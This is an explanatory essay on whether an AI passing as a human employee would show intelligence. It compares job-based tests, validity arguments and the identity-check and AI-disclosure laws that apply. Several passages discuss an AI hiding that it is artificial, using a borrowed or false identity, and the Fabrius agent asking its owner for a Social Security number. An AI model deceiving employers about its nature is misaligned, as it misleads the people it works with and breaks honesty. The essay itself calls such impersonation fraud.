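# Does passing as a human employee test intelligence, or only the handling of identity, paperwork and communication?

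## What is being disputed when an AI is asked to pass as a human employee?

Passing as a human employee is one of several proposed tests of machine intelligence. An AI applies for an ordinary job, usually a remote one, gets it, and keeps it while the employer and colleagues believe they are working with a person. The idea draws on two earlier tests. In the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a computer tries to convince an examiner, by typed conversation, that it is human. The employment test, which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of human jobs that machines can do. People disagree about what holding a job in this way would show about an AI's intelligence.

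Suppose an AI applies for a bookkeeping job at a firm with no office. It sends in a CV, does two video interviews, uploads a passport and a tax number, and gets the job. For six months it reconciles invoices, chases late payers and messages the same five colleagues every day, sometimes about football, and nobody notices anything odd.

A real case from early 2026 partly matches this scenario. Dan Botero, head of engineering at Anon, a company that works on authentication for AI agents, set up an agent named Octavius Fabrius and suggested that it try for a government job. Axios reported in *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs* (2026) that the agent sent all 278 applications within a week, through LinkedIn and Craigslist, and that its LinkedIn profile stated it was an AI. When it tried to register a company, it asked Botero for the required Social Security number, and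 he declined. A supplement company gave it a trial copywriting assignment, then turned it down because the writing was "too AI obvious unfortunately". *The Wild Story of "Octavius Fabrius"* (Wilser, 2026), a podcast interview with Botero, adds that the agent lost its LinkedIn profile and found a paid role.

### Passing and performing

The bookkeeping story involves two separate achievements, passing and performing. An AI passes if its employer and colleagues take it for a human. It performs if it does the job to the standard people expect of a human, whether or not anyone knows it is an AI.

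Passing as a human employee is different from doing the job well. An AI could get hired and chat pleasantly in meetings but botch the ledgers, or it could keep perfect ledgers under the name "Accounts Bot". Dunham (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that more companies are now putting AI agents on the organisation chart. Those agents need to do the work well, but they don't need to pass as human. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) bases a test on performance alone. A computer must carry out several days of remote work as well as a skilled human would, but it doesn't have to fool anyone.

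Failing to pass as human is not always easy to separate from failing at the work. "Too AI obvious" could mean that Fabrius failed at either, since advertising copy that reads as machine-made may simply be worse copy.

Getting through to July in the bookkeeping job takes five things:

1. A legal identity: a name, proof of the right to work, a tax number, an account to pay the wages into.
2. A history that somebody can check, with former employers, qualifications and referees who answer the phone.
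3. A convincing interview.
4. Sustained correspondence, meaning weeks or months of messages and calls with the same colleagues, who remember what was said.
5. The work itself.

Having a legal identity and a checkable history is part of passing as human. Employers confirm both through identity checks, the steps in hiring that establish who a candidate is rather than what the candidate can do. Doing the work is a matter of performing the job. Interviews and correspondence involve both passing and performing. An interviewer looks for signs of skill while assuming the candidate is a person, and a message to a colleague may be small talk about football or the only way to find out why an invoice is wrong.

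Some of these demands have become easier for machines faster than others. In *The Job Candidate Imitation Game*, an essay written for recruiters soon after the 2014 film about Turing, Russiello considered whether a computer could pass each stage of hiring. It could find vacancies, fill in forms and complete most online assessments, though essays might be a problem. Interviews were "Mostly Not Yet", and the background check was out of reach because computers have no birth certificates. Language models have since made the remarks about essays and interviews look dated, but Fabrius's trouble with the Social Security number suggests that the remark about birth certificates has held up better. If improvements in AI reduce one obstacle but not another, the two probably test different things.

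### Three positions

The dispute depends on the difference between general intelligence and narrow competence. General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn and do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't prepared for. Narrow competence is reliable skill at a limited set of tasks that doesn't carry over to others, like that of a program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else. Researchers disagree about how to define both terms more precisely, but these rough definitions are enough to describe the dispute.

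Some people think a job requires so many abilities that only general intelligence would suffice. A bookkeeper, for example, has to learn the firm's peculiar invoicing system, remember in June a promise made in March, notice that a supplier's bank details have changed and suspect fraud, and give a manager unwelcome news. A programmer might prepare an AI for any one of these tasks, but preparing it for all of them, and for whatever else turns up, looks much the same as giving it general intelligence. Russiello accepts this inference outright and would count a computer as intelligent if a company hired it before realising what it was. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in a 2022 interview. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire*, he described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as able to do anything "you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing",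 including learning to be a doctor or a competent programmer. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats Nilsson's employment test as more demanding than a test in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

*Beyond the Turing Test*, a 2023 essay on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, written in the year GPT-4 was released, makes a more careful argument for this view. It argues that short tests suit language models because a short question cannot depend on much background, whereas a manager's question about how to change the product plan after a competitor's announcement yesterday does. The essay concludes that a good test should need the kind of knowledge an employee picks up on the job, and should take a human a long while to complete, because only then does it exercise learning, exploration and the correction of mistakes. Six months of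 bookkeeping fits that description fairly well.

Others see the same six months mostly as a problem of documents. An AI cannot get a lawful Social Security number by reasoning well, while a newborn baby can have one. Websites put up similar barriers. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent named Cass email, social media accounts and a payment card, and asked it to buy 50 paperclips. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that Cass found a bargain but could not get past the checks that keep bots out, and ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs along the way. Its failure to complete the purchase is weak evidence about whether it could shop. On this view, having to pass as human adds a burden unrelated to intelligence, and the essay on Am I Stronger Yet? agrees at least that making a computer act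 human "obscures the key question of intelligence".

Getting round an identity check might take intelligence, even though satisfying one does not. Fabrius at least thought to ask for a number. A system would have shown some skill at persuasion if it had talked a stranger into lending a passport, but none if its owner had simply handed one over.

Another objection, separate from the paperwork, is that even excellent work may show only narrow competence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in *Beyond the Turing Test*, observes that people are good at watching a person do one task and guessing what else that person can do. He says this skill fails with AI because the range of things a program can do well "may be extraordinarily narrow", far narrower than any person's. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, similarly notes that exam designers assume that everyone taking the exam shares the basic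 features of human intelligence, which an AI may not.

This objection has some historical support. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do little else. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle that starts when someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence because no mechanical solution is apparent. Employment could be the next such test. RethinkX's *Myth* (2026) argues that machines can disrupt labour without general intelligence, because a job is a bundle of specific tasks and automating those is enough. Miessler (2026), in *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI*, describes a product very like the one in the bookkeeping case, which goes through new employee orientation, takes instruction from a manager, talks to the team and ships results. Miessler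 calls this "Soft AGI", an emulation of general learning good enough to replace knowledge workers, and keeps "Hard AGI" for a system that can actually learn as generally as a human.

The complaint about documents and the complaint about narrow competence are easy to confuse, since both are reasons to doubt that an AI proves itself intelligent by passing as a human employee. But they have different remedies. An experimenter can address the first by letting the AI work under its own name and judging it on the work. This would not address the second, which requires testing the AI on other jobs, preferably ones its makers did not foresee.

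### Construct validity

The dispute is about construct validity, psychologists' term for how far a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the idea grew out of psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. Machine intelligence is at least as hard to verify, and AI researchers have often been careless about construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or none.

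In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article that covers work samples (tests in which a candidate does a piece of the actual job) as well as written exams, the psychologist Samuel Messick identified two ways a test can fail, one of which is to measure something extra. If a history exam consists of long, tangled paragraphs, a pupil who knows the history but reads poorly will get a mark that understates what the pupil knows. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty. Something extra can also make a test too easy, as when a reading test happens to use a passage that a pupil already knows well, which Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. Both are forms of construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the quality in question.

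A test can also leave out part of what it should measure. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) repeats Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's remark that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A high score on the exam does not show whether the candidate can calm a client or spot the clause that will cause trouble in two years.

Messick warned that every assessment both measures some things irrelevant to the ability being tested and leaves out parts of that ability. In the bookkeeping job, the passport check makes the test harder for an AI that has no passport and easier for one whose owner supplies a good forgery, for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The job also leaves out most of what people do, however well the AI does it. Human help is a particular worry, because an AI can seem more capable than it is if its owner sits the video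 interview for it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) deals with the reverse case, in which human candidates copy an AI's answers and so appear more skilled than they are.

Messick also argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. An employer who wants to know whether a candidate can lawfully be employed should ask for a passport, but the passport becomes irrelevant when somebody reads the outcome as a measure of intelligence.

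People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as irrelevant. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of the broader quality that American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". Similarly, remembering which football team a colleague supports is a small piece of evidence for general intelligence if that includes dealing with people. Otherwise, the football chat is just another thing the AI must handle to get to the ledgers. Data from the six months can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on what "intelligence" is supposed to cover.

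### The likelihood ratio

Even a flawed test can tell an observer something. The usual way to say how much is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two rival hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the AI has general intelligence) ÷ P(result, if it has only narrow competence)

In an invented example, a generally intelligent AI has a 90% chance of lasting six months in the bookkeeping job, and a narrowly competent one has a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio for success is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. An observer who initially gave general intelligence a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by 3 after the AI succeeded. The new odds would be 3 to 4, or about 43%, which is a real increase but well short of proof.

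If both kinds of AI had a 60% chance of passing, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change. Passing would then be no evidence for either hypothesis, however impressive it looked.

Much of the dispute is about the bottom number in the ratio, the chance that a narrowly competent AI would last to July. Someone who thinks only general intelligence could keep the job puts that chance near zero, which makes the ratio very large. Someone who expects ordinary automation to manage it puts the chance nearly as high as the top number.

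Identity checks can make failure much weaker evidence about an AI's general intelligence while leaving the evidence from success unchanged. Suppose only one AI in twenty gets through the checks, and that general intelligence makes no difference to this. The chance of getting hired and lasting six months falls from 90% to 4.5% for the generally intelligent AI and from 30% to 1.5% for the narrow one, so the ratio is still 3. Without the checks, their chances of failing would be 10% and 70%, and an observer who saw an AI fail would have good reason to doubt its general intelligence. With the checks, the chances of failing are 95.5% and 98.5%, so the observer would learn almost nothing from a failure.

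Hidden help makes success weaker evidence of general intelligence. If an owner quietly corrects the narrow AI's worst mistakes, raising its chance of lasting from 30% to 80%, while the generally intelligent AI stays at 90%, the generally intelligent AI goes from being 3 times as likely to last as the narrow one to about 1.1 times as likely.

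## Which tests of machine intelligence are based on holding a job?

People have proposed at least half a dozen tests that assess a machine's abilities by giving it a job. The tests differ in how long the job lasts, how many jobs the machine must do, who judges the work and whether the machine has to fool anyone.

### The employment test

Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* (2005) as a replacement for Turing's imitation game. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that follows emerging technologies, reprints the central passage. AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. They were far from passing in 2005, but the test also measures progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. The passage does not require machines to hide that they are machines.

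The jobs come from America's Job Bank, which Nilsson (2008) described as a list of more than 1,500 jobs in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. His 22 examples include paralegal, geographer, proofreader and marriage counsellor, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. By a rough count, a person could do eight or nine of the 22 from a laptop, so an AI with flawless office skills and no body would score about 40% on the sample and would need good robots to score higher. That seems fair if intelligence includes coping with a physical environment. If it doesn't, the robotics is an irrelevant difficulty, and most of the later proposals avoid it by considering only remote work.

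Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointed out that humans do all of those things. No one person does them all, however, and MIRI concedes that this makes the test a bit unfair, since probably nobody could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. It defends the test by arguing that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that a generally intelligent machine, which needs no sleep and forgets almost nothing, should do so much sooner.

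Nilsson also loosened the test later in the same paper, as MIRI points out, so that an examiner can ask whether machines are capable of taking over jobs instead of counting the jobs they have actually taken over. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Another reason to prefer capability is that organisations are slow to change. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* suggests that software engineers felt the effects of AI early partly because the tech industry is comfortable with new systems, while health care is not. A score based on actual replacement would depend on both what machines can do and how willing hospitals are to change their routines.

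To measure capability, MIRI suggests a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Exams are convenient, but they have the same problem as the bar exam, which leaves out most of what lawyers do.

Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, some of them from human teachers. He did not want researchers to reach a high score by writing a separate program for each job. The system would start with a minimal but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. His 2008 slides place this approach alongside Turing's idea of a "child programme" that people would educate. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted Nilsson's goal and contrasted it with IBM's Watson,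 which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson's technology to call-centre support, engineers would have had to reprogram a good deal of it and get people to score new data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task.

The score doesn't reflect this preference. A set of 1,500 separate programs, none of them able to learn, would score 100%, and so would a single system that had learned all 1,500 jobs from manuals and supervisors. To tell them apart, an examiner would have to create a new job and see which could learn it.

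### Trial projects and job offers

In a 2023 essay on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, Steve Newman asks whether an AI can "hold down a job". He defines human-level performance on a task as the level at which employers would stop paying humans to do it. The AI is therefore compared with the people who normally do the task, who are usually better at it than the average person. Newman wants a separate answer for each area of work rather than an overall verdict on whether the AI is intelligent.

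Newman finds several problems with applying this definition by counting the workers whom AI has displaced. Often nobody has the data. The count also lags behind what AI can do, because employers take time to trust a new system and some regulations require a licensed person. It can also overstate AI's ability, since an AI that works cheaply around the clock might displace people before it is as good as they are, although he expects this effect to be small.

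Newman would borrow the trial project from hiring. To evaluate an AI as a software engineer, an examiner would give it a coding project that would take a skilled person hours, days or preferably longer. Graders would then check whether the program meets its requirements and how efficient and maintainable it is. Newman admits that he can't see how to devise a self-contained project for jobs with a lot of interaction with co-workers or customers. This is a large gap, which includes the work of a bookkeeper who chases late payers.

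Russiello's proposal, on the website of HR Avatar, a company that sells hiring tests, only requires a computer to get hired before anybody realises what it is. Russiello would measure progress by how many stages of hiring it could complete undetected. The test ends before the first day of work, so a computer hired as a bookkeeper would pass even if it never did any bookkeeping. The test can also reward worse performance, since Russiello notes that the computer would have to slow down on a typing test to avoid detection. The post is half playful, but it is a useful example of a test that measures only whether a machine can pass as human.

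### The economic Turing test

In a July 2025 podcast interview, Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a test that involves both passing as human and doing the job. An employer contracts an agent for a particular job for one or three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent and it "turns out to be a machine", it has passed the economic Turing test for that role (*Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, 2025). Mann says he did not come up with the idea.

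Mann extends the test to the whole economy by using a basket of jobs, weighted by money, much like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. If agents could pass for about half of the basket, he would say that transformative AI had arrived, meaning AI that is visibly changing society and the economy. He prefers this term to AGI and says that the exact thresholds don't matter much. His main interest, then, is in economic effects, and anyone who treats a pass as a measure of intelligence is using the test for a different purpose.

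The choice of weights can greatly change the score. For example, a town might have 100 workers: 70 shop assistants who earn $20,000 a year each, 20 programmers who earn $100,000 and 10 geographers who earn $60,000. An AI that can do only the programming would score 33% if the examiner counts types of job, as Nilsson's list suggests, and 20% if the examiner counts workers. Weighted by pay, it would score 50%, enough to reach Mann's threshold, because the programmers earn $2 million of the town's $4 million. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader asked whether a forecast that defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs was counting individual jobs or types of job.

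Mann's wording implies that the employer believes the agent is a person until after the decision. This secrecy works much like blinding in a drug trial. A manager who doesn't know which workers are machines can't rate them lower or higher for being machines.

There is some reason to worry about such bias. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack, a workplace messaging service. He said colleagues "really don't like" it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with tasks they would happily do if the coworker asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression of one company, and ChatGPT was running errands for a person, not holding a job. Still, if colleagues ignored an openly artificial bookkeeper, it would get less done than an equally able one that they took for human.

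The secrecy also creates a problem that Mann doesn't mention, because an agent that signs a real contract needs a legal identity. An employment agency could solve this by supplying a mixture of human and artificial workers under pseudonyms and handling the papers and wages itself. The manager still wouldn't know which workers were artificial, and the agent wouldn't need a passport, though it would still have to sound human for up to three months.

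### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the drop-in remote worker as a forecast of a product, and other people have since used his description as a test. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes an AI agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new human hire, messages colleagues on Slack, joins Zoom calls and uses the company's software. It can also complete, on its own, a big project that would take a person weeks.

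The term "drop-in" refers to how little the employer has to change. Aschenbrenner expects that companies will have to do a lot of tedious work, such as changing workflows and building infrastructure, to get value from less capable models. A drop-in worker would fit the arrangements that companies already have for people. It resembles a human hire because that is convenient for the employer, and its colleagues can know that they are messaging an AI.

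Aschenbrenner is less clear about how much such a worker must be able to do. He writes of automating basically all jobs that people could do remotely, but he also says that by AGI he means a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, or do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. These standards differ, because an AI might well be able to do the engineering long before it could run a charity's fundraising.

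This vagueness became a practical problem when Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, turned the idea into a prediction market, where people bet on the answer to a question. Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* resolves to yes if the public learns by 24 December 2027 that a company has created roughly what Aschenbrenner described, even if the company uses it only internally. Mowshowitz will accept Aschenbrenner's word on whether this has happened, and will decide himself if Aschenbrenner doesn't say. The market stood at 61% in December 2024. One commenter pointed out that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction. Another asked whether the question concerned a general-purpose worker or a software engineer, and thought the engineer would be much easier to build. A third doubted that the worker would be "drop-in" at all, expecting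 it to need far more feedback than a new employee. A fourth said that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra articulated the concept before Aschenbrenner did.

### The Turing-AGI Test

Ng's test of January 2026 most resembles an experiment. The subject, either a computer or a skilled professional human, gets a machine with internet access, a web browser and Zoom, but no webcam. A judge designs several days of work. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls, with feedback throughout. To pass, the computer has to match the skilled human.

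Ng keeps one feature of Turing's original, the judge's freedom to ask anything. AI companies know in advance what most benchmarks look like and end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. In Ng's test, the subject doesn't find out what the job is until the test begins. Together with the training period, this comes close to testing educability, which Nilsson wanted to test but left out of his score. A program built only for bookkeeping would be no use if the judge chose call-centre work. Coping with one unexpected job may still not show general intelligence. The judge's freedom also makes results hard to compare, since one judge may set three days of data entry and another a week of settling disputes between customers.

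Ng dropped the requirement to fool anybody partly because contestants in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, had needed to simulate human typing errors to convince the judges. He also wants to counter hype, since he thinks businesses that claim to be close to AGI usually use a much lower standard than the public has in mind. He would be pleased if every system that entered a competition failed.

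### How forecasters wrote identity out of the test

Prediction markets have produced some unusually careful discussion of what should count as machine intelligence, because bettors want to know in advance what would settle a question. Daniel Reeves wanted Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* to capture human-level intelligence, "mentally, not physically", without resolving on a technicality. He based the question on Aschenbrenner's remote worker. An earlier version also required an AI to pass a long Turing test, with expert judges, highly educated human competitors and interviews of at least two hours. Even then, Reeves planned to disregard a failure if the judges had identified the AI because it was too smart or too fast.

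A reader objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting what it was. Reeves first tried to save the test by having the human competitors also pretend to be artificial, which would make it pointless to ask "are you human?" Another reader argued that passing as human is an extra skill, one that the humans being compared with the AI don't need. Reeves thought such problems were fixable but conceded, and in the later version a Turing test is neither necessary nor sufficient. He also gives a reason to distrust a pass, which is that an AI might stay coherent for a few hours without being able to plan and solve problems over weeks or months. Reeves wants to make sure that an AI does not pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its capability. This is very close to Messick's complaint about irrelevant difficulty and easiness.

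Under the standard he proposed instead, anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer an AI. "Legal / ethical / PR reasons to prefer a human don't count," he wrote, and neither does an occasional need to do something in person. Cost does count, but an employer should be able to do better with a human only by spending a fortune on someone exceptional or by saving money on someone barely literate. Reeves told people not to bet until he had finished the definition. By April 2025 he was leaning towards one from a Google DeepMind paper, but had not decided whether the AI would have to be competent, expert or a virtuoso.

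If the owner of the bookkeeping firm said, "I'd take the AI, but the tax office wants a number", that would count as a vote for the AI under Reeves's standard. It is harder to say how the standard applies to colleagues who won't answer an AI's messages, because their reluctance isn't obviously a legal, ethical or publicity reason, and it reduces how much work gets done.

Nathan Young removed identity differently, by excluding the jobs that depend on it. His Manifold question, *Will AI automate all remote jobs*, leaves out lawyers, doctors and other licensed professionals because the law requires a human to do those jobs. An AI that argued cases better than every barrister in the country would therefore get some credit under Reeves's standard but none under Young's.

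Young's market also depends on actual replacement. AI systems must be commercially available, working at scale and doing all of the eligible jobs, with no human needed for any part of them. A commenter asked what would happen if AI could do the work but had not yet replaced people everywhere. Nilsson had avoided this problem by asking about capability. As the criteria stand, a single remote job that still needs a person would make the answer no. Traders put the chance of a yes at 6% in May 2025. A no would be very weak evidence about how intelligent the AI of 2026 is, because a generally intelligent AI would be very likely to miss the target too, almost as likely as an AI without general intelligence.

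### The proposals compared

| Test | Must people mistake it for a human? | Must it have papers? | How long does it last? | How many jobs? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | No | No | Not specified | A fraction of more than 1,500 | Not specified; vocational examiners in one version |
| Trial project | No | No | Hours, days or longer | One per project | Whoever grades the project |
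| Job candidate imitation game | Yes | Yes, for the background check | Until the company hires it | One | The recruiter |
| Economic Turing test | Yes, until the hiring decision | Not stated, but a real contract would need them | One to three months | One per test; half of all jobs by pay for "transformative AI" | The employer |
| Drop-in remote worker | No | No | Weeks for a big project | Almost all remote jobs | Aschenbrenner or Mowshowitz, in the betting version |
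| Turing-AGI Test | No | No | Several days | One, kept secret beforehand | The person who designs the tasks |
| Reeves's market | No | No | Not specified | Almost all remote work | Reeves, or someone he appoints |
| Young's market | No | No; it leaves out jobs that legally need a human | Until 1 January 2027 | All eligible remote jobs | Young, as the market's creator |

Six of the eight proposals test only whether the machine can do the job. Mann's also requires it to pass as human, and Russiello's requires only that it pass. The proportion doesn't mean much because the proposals aren't independent. Reeves, for instance, borrowed Aschenbrenner's worker. The reasons for not testing imitation are better evidence than the count. Newman, Ng and the readers who persuaded Reeves all objected that imitating a human is a separate skill from the one they wanted to measure.

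The complaint that such tests measure paperwork therefore applies fully to Russiello's proposal, and to Mann's if somebody runs it with real contracts. It hardly applies to the others, including the employment test and the Turing-AGI Test. Critics of those two would do better to ask how many jobs an AI has to do and whether its makers knew in advance which ones.

Mann's test does have an advantage, because an employer who has paid for three months of work has a strong reason to examine it before paying for more. Second Thoughts attributes early "passes" of the Turing test mainly to unqualified judges, who had little reason to look hard. Three months is also the longest period that any of the proposals sets for a single worker, and it is half as long as the bookkeeping job.

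A machine that doesn't have to pass as human still has to communicate. Aschenbrenner's worker has to message its colleagues, Ng's trainee has to deal with callers, and Newman could not design a project for jobs that consist largely of such exchanges. But in these tests the communication counts as part of the work. For example, a caller who is owed a refund has to get the right amount, whether the caller thinks they are talking to a person or a machine.

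## Can an AI meet the identity and background checks at all?

An AI cannot honestly complete the checks that American and British employers make on new employees, and becoming more intelligent would not help. Most of the checks confirm facts about a person's birth, nationality or past, and an AI has none of these. References are a partial exception.

| Step in hiring | What it confirms | Could more ability make this true of an AI? |
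|---|---|---|
| US Form I-9 and E-Verify | Identity, and citizenship or permission to work | No |
| UK right-to-work check | Identity, and a qualifying immigration status | No |
| Criminal-record check | What official records hold about an identified person | No |
| Employment history | Who employed the person, and when | No, because nobody can legally employ an AI |
| References | What earlier employers thought of the person's work | Partly, since a customer could truthfully praise an AI's work |
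| Tax and payroll | Whose wages these are, and who owes tax on them | No |

### Right to work

Every new employee in the United States fills in Form I-9, the *Employment Eligibility Verification* form from US Citizenship and Immigration Services. The employee gives a name, address and date of birth, then ticks a box to declare under penalty of perjury that they are a citizen, noncitizen national, lawful permanent resident or alien authorised to work, and the form has no box for something that isn't a person.

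The employer then has three business days from the start date to examine documents. A US passport is enough by itself. Otherwise the employee can combine proof of identity, such as a driver's licence, with proof of permission to work, such as a birth certificate. Someone under 18 with no better proof of identity can use a nursery school record. The employee's ability to do the job is not part of this check.

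Some employers also enter the details from the form into E-Verify, an online system that compares them with government records. According to its official website, it returns a result in three to five seconds. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the person isn't allowed to work, and the employer can't penalise an employee who is still trying to resolve it. Someone who changed surname after marrying can usually resolve a mismatch because a correct record of them exists, but there is no such record for an AI.

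British law relies on the same kind of fact. The Home Office's *Employer's guide to right to work checks* (2026) defines the right to work as being allowed to be employed "by virtue of qualifying immigration status". British and Irish citizens and people with settled status have this right. According to *Right to work checks*, a summary for employers by the law firm Kingsley Napley, almost everyone else needs a visa.

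A British employer can check a worker by inspecting original documents, using a government website or going through a registered identity-checking company. In every case the employer must be satisfied that the person checked is the person who will do the work. If somebody lent an AI a genuine passport, the check would cover the passport's owner, not the AI doing the work.

Freelancing used to be a way to avoid these checks. The Home Office guide, published in draft in July 2026, extends them to individual subcontractors and to people who find customers through online matching services, starting on 1 October. An AI looking for odd jobs on a British platform would then face much the same obstacle as one applying for a permanent post.

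### Background, references and pay

American employers often buy a background report on a candidate. They need the candidate's written permission, and the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns applicants that an employer may reject them if they refuse. An AI's owner could sign, but the report would then be about the owner.

In Britain the usual criminal-record check is a *DBS check*, issued by a government body called the Disclosure and Barring Service. The checks range from a basic one, which shows unspent convictions and conditional cautions, to an enhanced one that can include information held by local police. If a basic check finds nothing, the certificate states that no information is held. That would be true of an AI, which has no convictions, but it would also be true of any inanimate object. The certificate is useful to an employer only because someone has first established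 whose record it is. For basic checks, the Service requires applicants who have shown their documents over a video link to present them again in person, normally before they start work.

Employment history is harder to classify. An AI has no former employers in the legal sense, but a firm that had used it for a year might be happy to say that it kept the books well. That reference would be evidence of performance, and the AI would have earned it by its own ability. An employer would need to treat it with more care than a human reference, though, because the maker may have since replaced the model that the firm is describing.

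Tax numbers mostly follow from a person's legal status. The British government automatically issues a National Insurance number to most migrants who get permission to come as skilled workers. In the United States, USCIS's *Instructions for Form I-9, Employment Eligibility Verification* (2023) let an employee who has the right documents start work while waiting for a Social Security number, but the number must still belong to a person. The person or company running an agent like Fabrius receives whatever it earns and owes the tax.

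### Who can stand behind an AI?

Neither country treats an AI as a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, but even they can't be employees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2024), which govern Form I-9, allow an employer to be a corporation but require an employee to be "an individual". If Congress gave AIs the same standing as companies, AIs could presumably sign contracts, but they still couldn't honestly fill in the form as employees.

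An independent contractor, on the other hand, can be an individual or an entity, so an AI can work honestly through a company that sells its services. The Home Office guide gives a similar example of a graphic designer who works for a client through the designer's own company. The client doesn't check the designer's right to work, because it is buying a service from another business. A firm could likewise buy invoice reconciliation from the AI's owner without anyone needing to show a passport.

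Selling the AI's work through a company is enough for Nilsson's employment test or Ng's Turing-AGI Test, which require only that the AI do the work. It may also be enough for the trial period in Mann's economic Turing test, if the client assumes that a human at the supplier is doing the work. But Mann's test ends with the employer deciding to hire the agent, and then there is no individual to put on the payroll. Somebody would have to supply a false identity or pretend that a human employee was doing the work. Human impostors have got jobs this way, but it is fraud, and false statements on Form I-9 can lead to prison.

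A business can use AI openly without meeting these checks, which are an obstacle only when someone presents the AI as an employee. An accounting program doesn't need a visa, and neither does a much more capable agent that the firm calls "Accounts Bot".

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Even if an AI passed the paperwork checks, it would generally have to reveal what it is in the European Union. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. The rule covers professionals as well as consumers, so it would cover human colleagues.

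This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT notes that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed some other parts of the Act, did not change that date. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes one grace period, which covered only the marking of AI-generated content by older systems and ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

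The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the rule to agents. An agent that manages correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, no later than the first interaction. An email from an agent might carry an AI label at the top. Calling the agent an "assistant" is too vague, and a notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the best indication of how regulators will read it.

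An exception applies where it would already be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that the other party is an AI. An AI that passes as human can hardly rely on this exception, because passing means its nature isn't obvious.

Calling the exercise an experiment doesn't solve the problem either. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but the European Commission guidelines say that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which seems to rule out six months in a real accounts department. A general warning that some workers were artificial probably wouldn't be enough for an employment agency that supplied a mixture of humans and AIs under pseudonyms, since the guidelines reject general notices such as "Services on this website use AI".

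A human could lawfully act as a go-between. If a person properly reviews the AI's messages and sends them as the main correspondent, the duty to disclose doesn't apply. But a go-between who corrected the AI's mistakes would be secretly helping it.

The Act does not apply to a test run entirely in the United States if none of the output is used in the EU. In the EU, the worry that Reeves's reader had about honest AIs becomes a legal problem, because an AI that complied with the Act would have to tell the bookkeeping firm it was an AI before anyone had seen its work.

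### Able people without papers

Right-to-work checks don't measure ability in humans either. The employer only has to establish whether the law allows the person to take the job, so a brilliant mathematician with no permission to work in Britain should fail the check, even though a British citizen who can barely add up should pass.

A person can go from passing these checks to failing them without any change in ability. If an accountant's visa runs out on Friday, the accountant knows just as much about accounting on Monday but can no longer lawfully do the job. American employers have to check some workers again when their permission to work expires.

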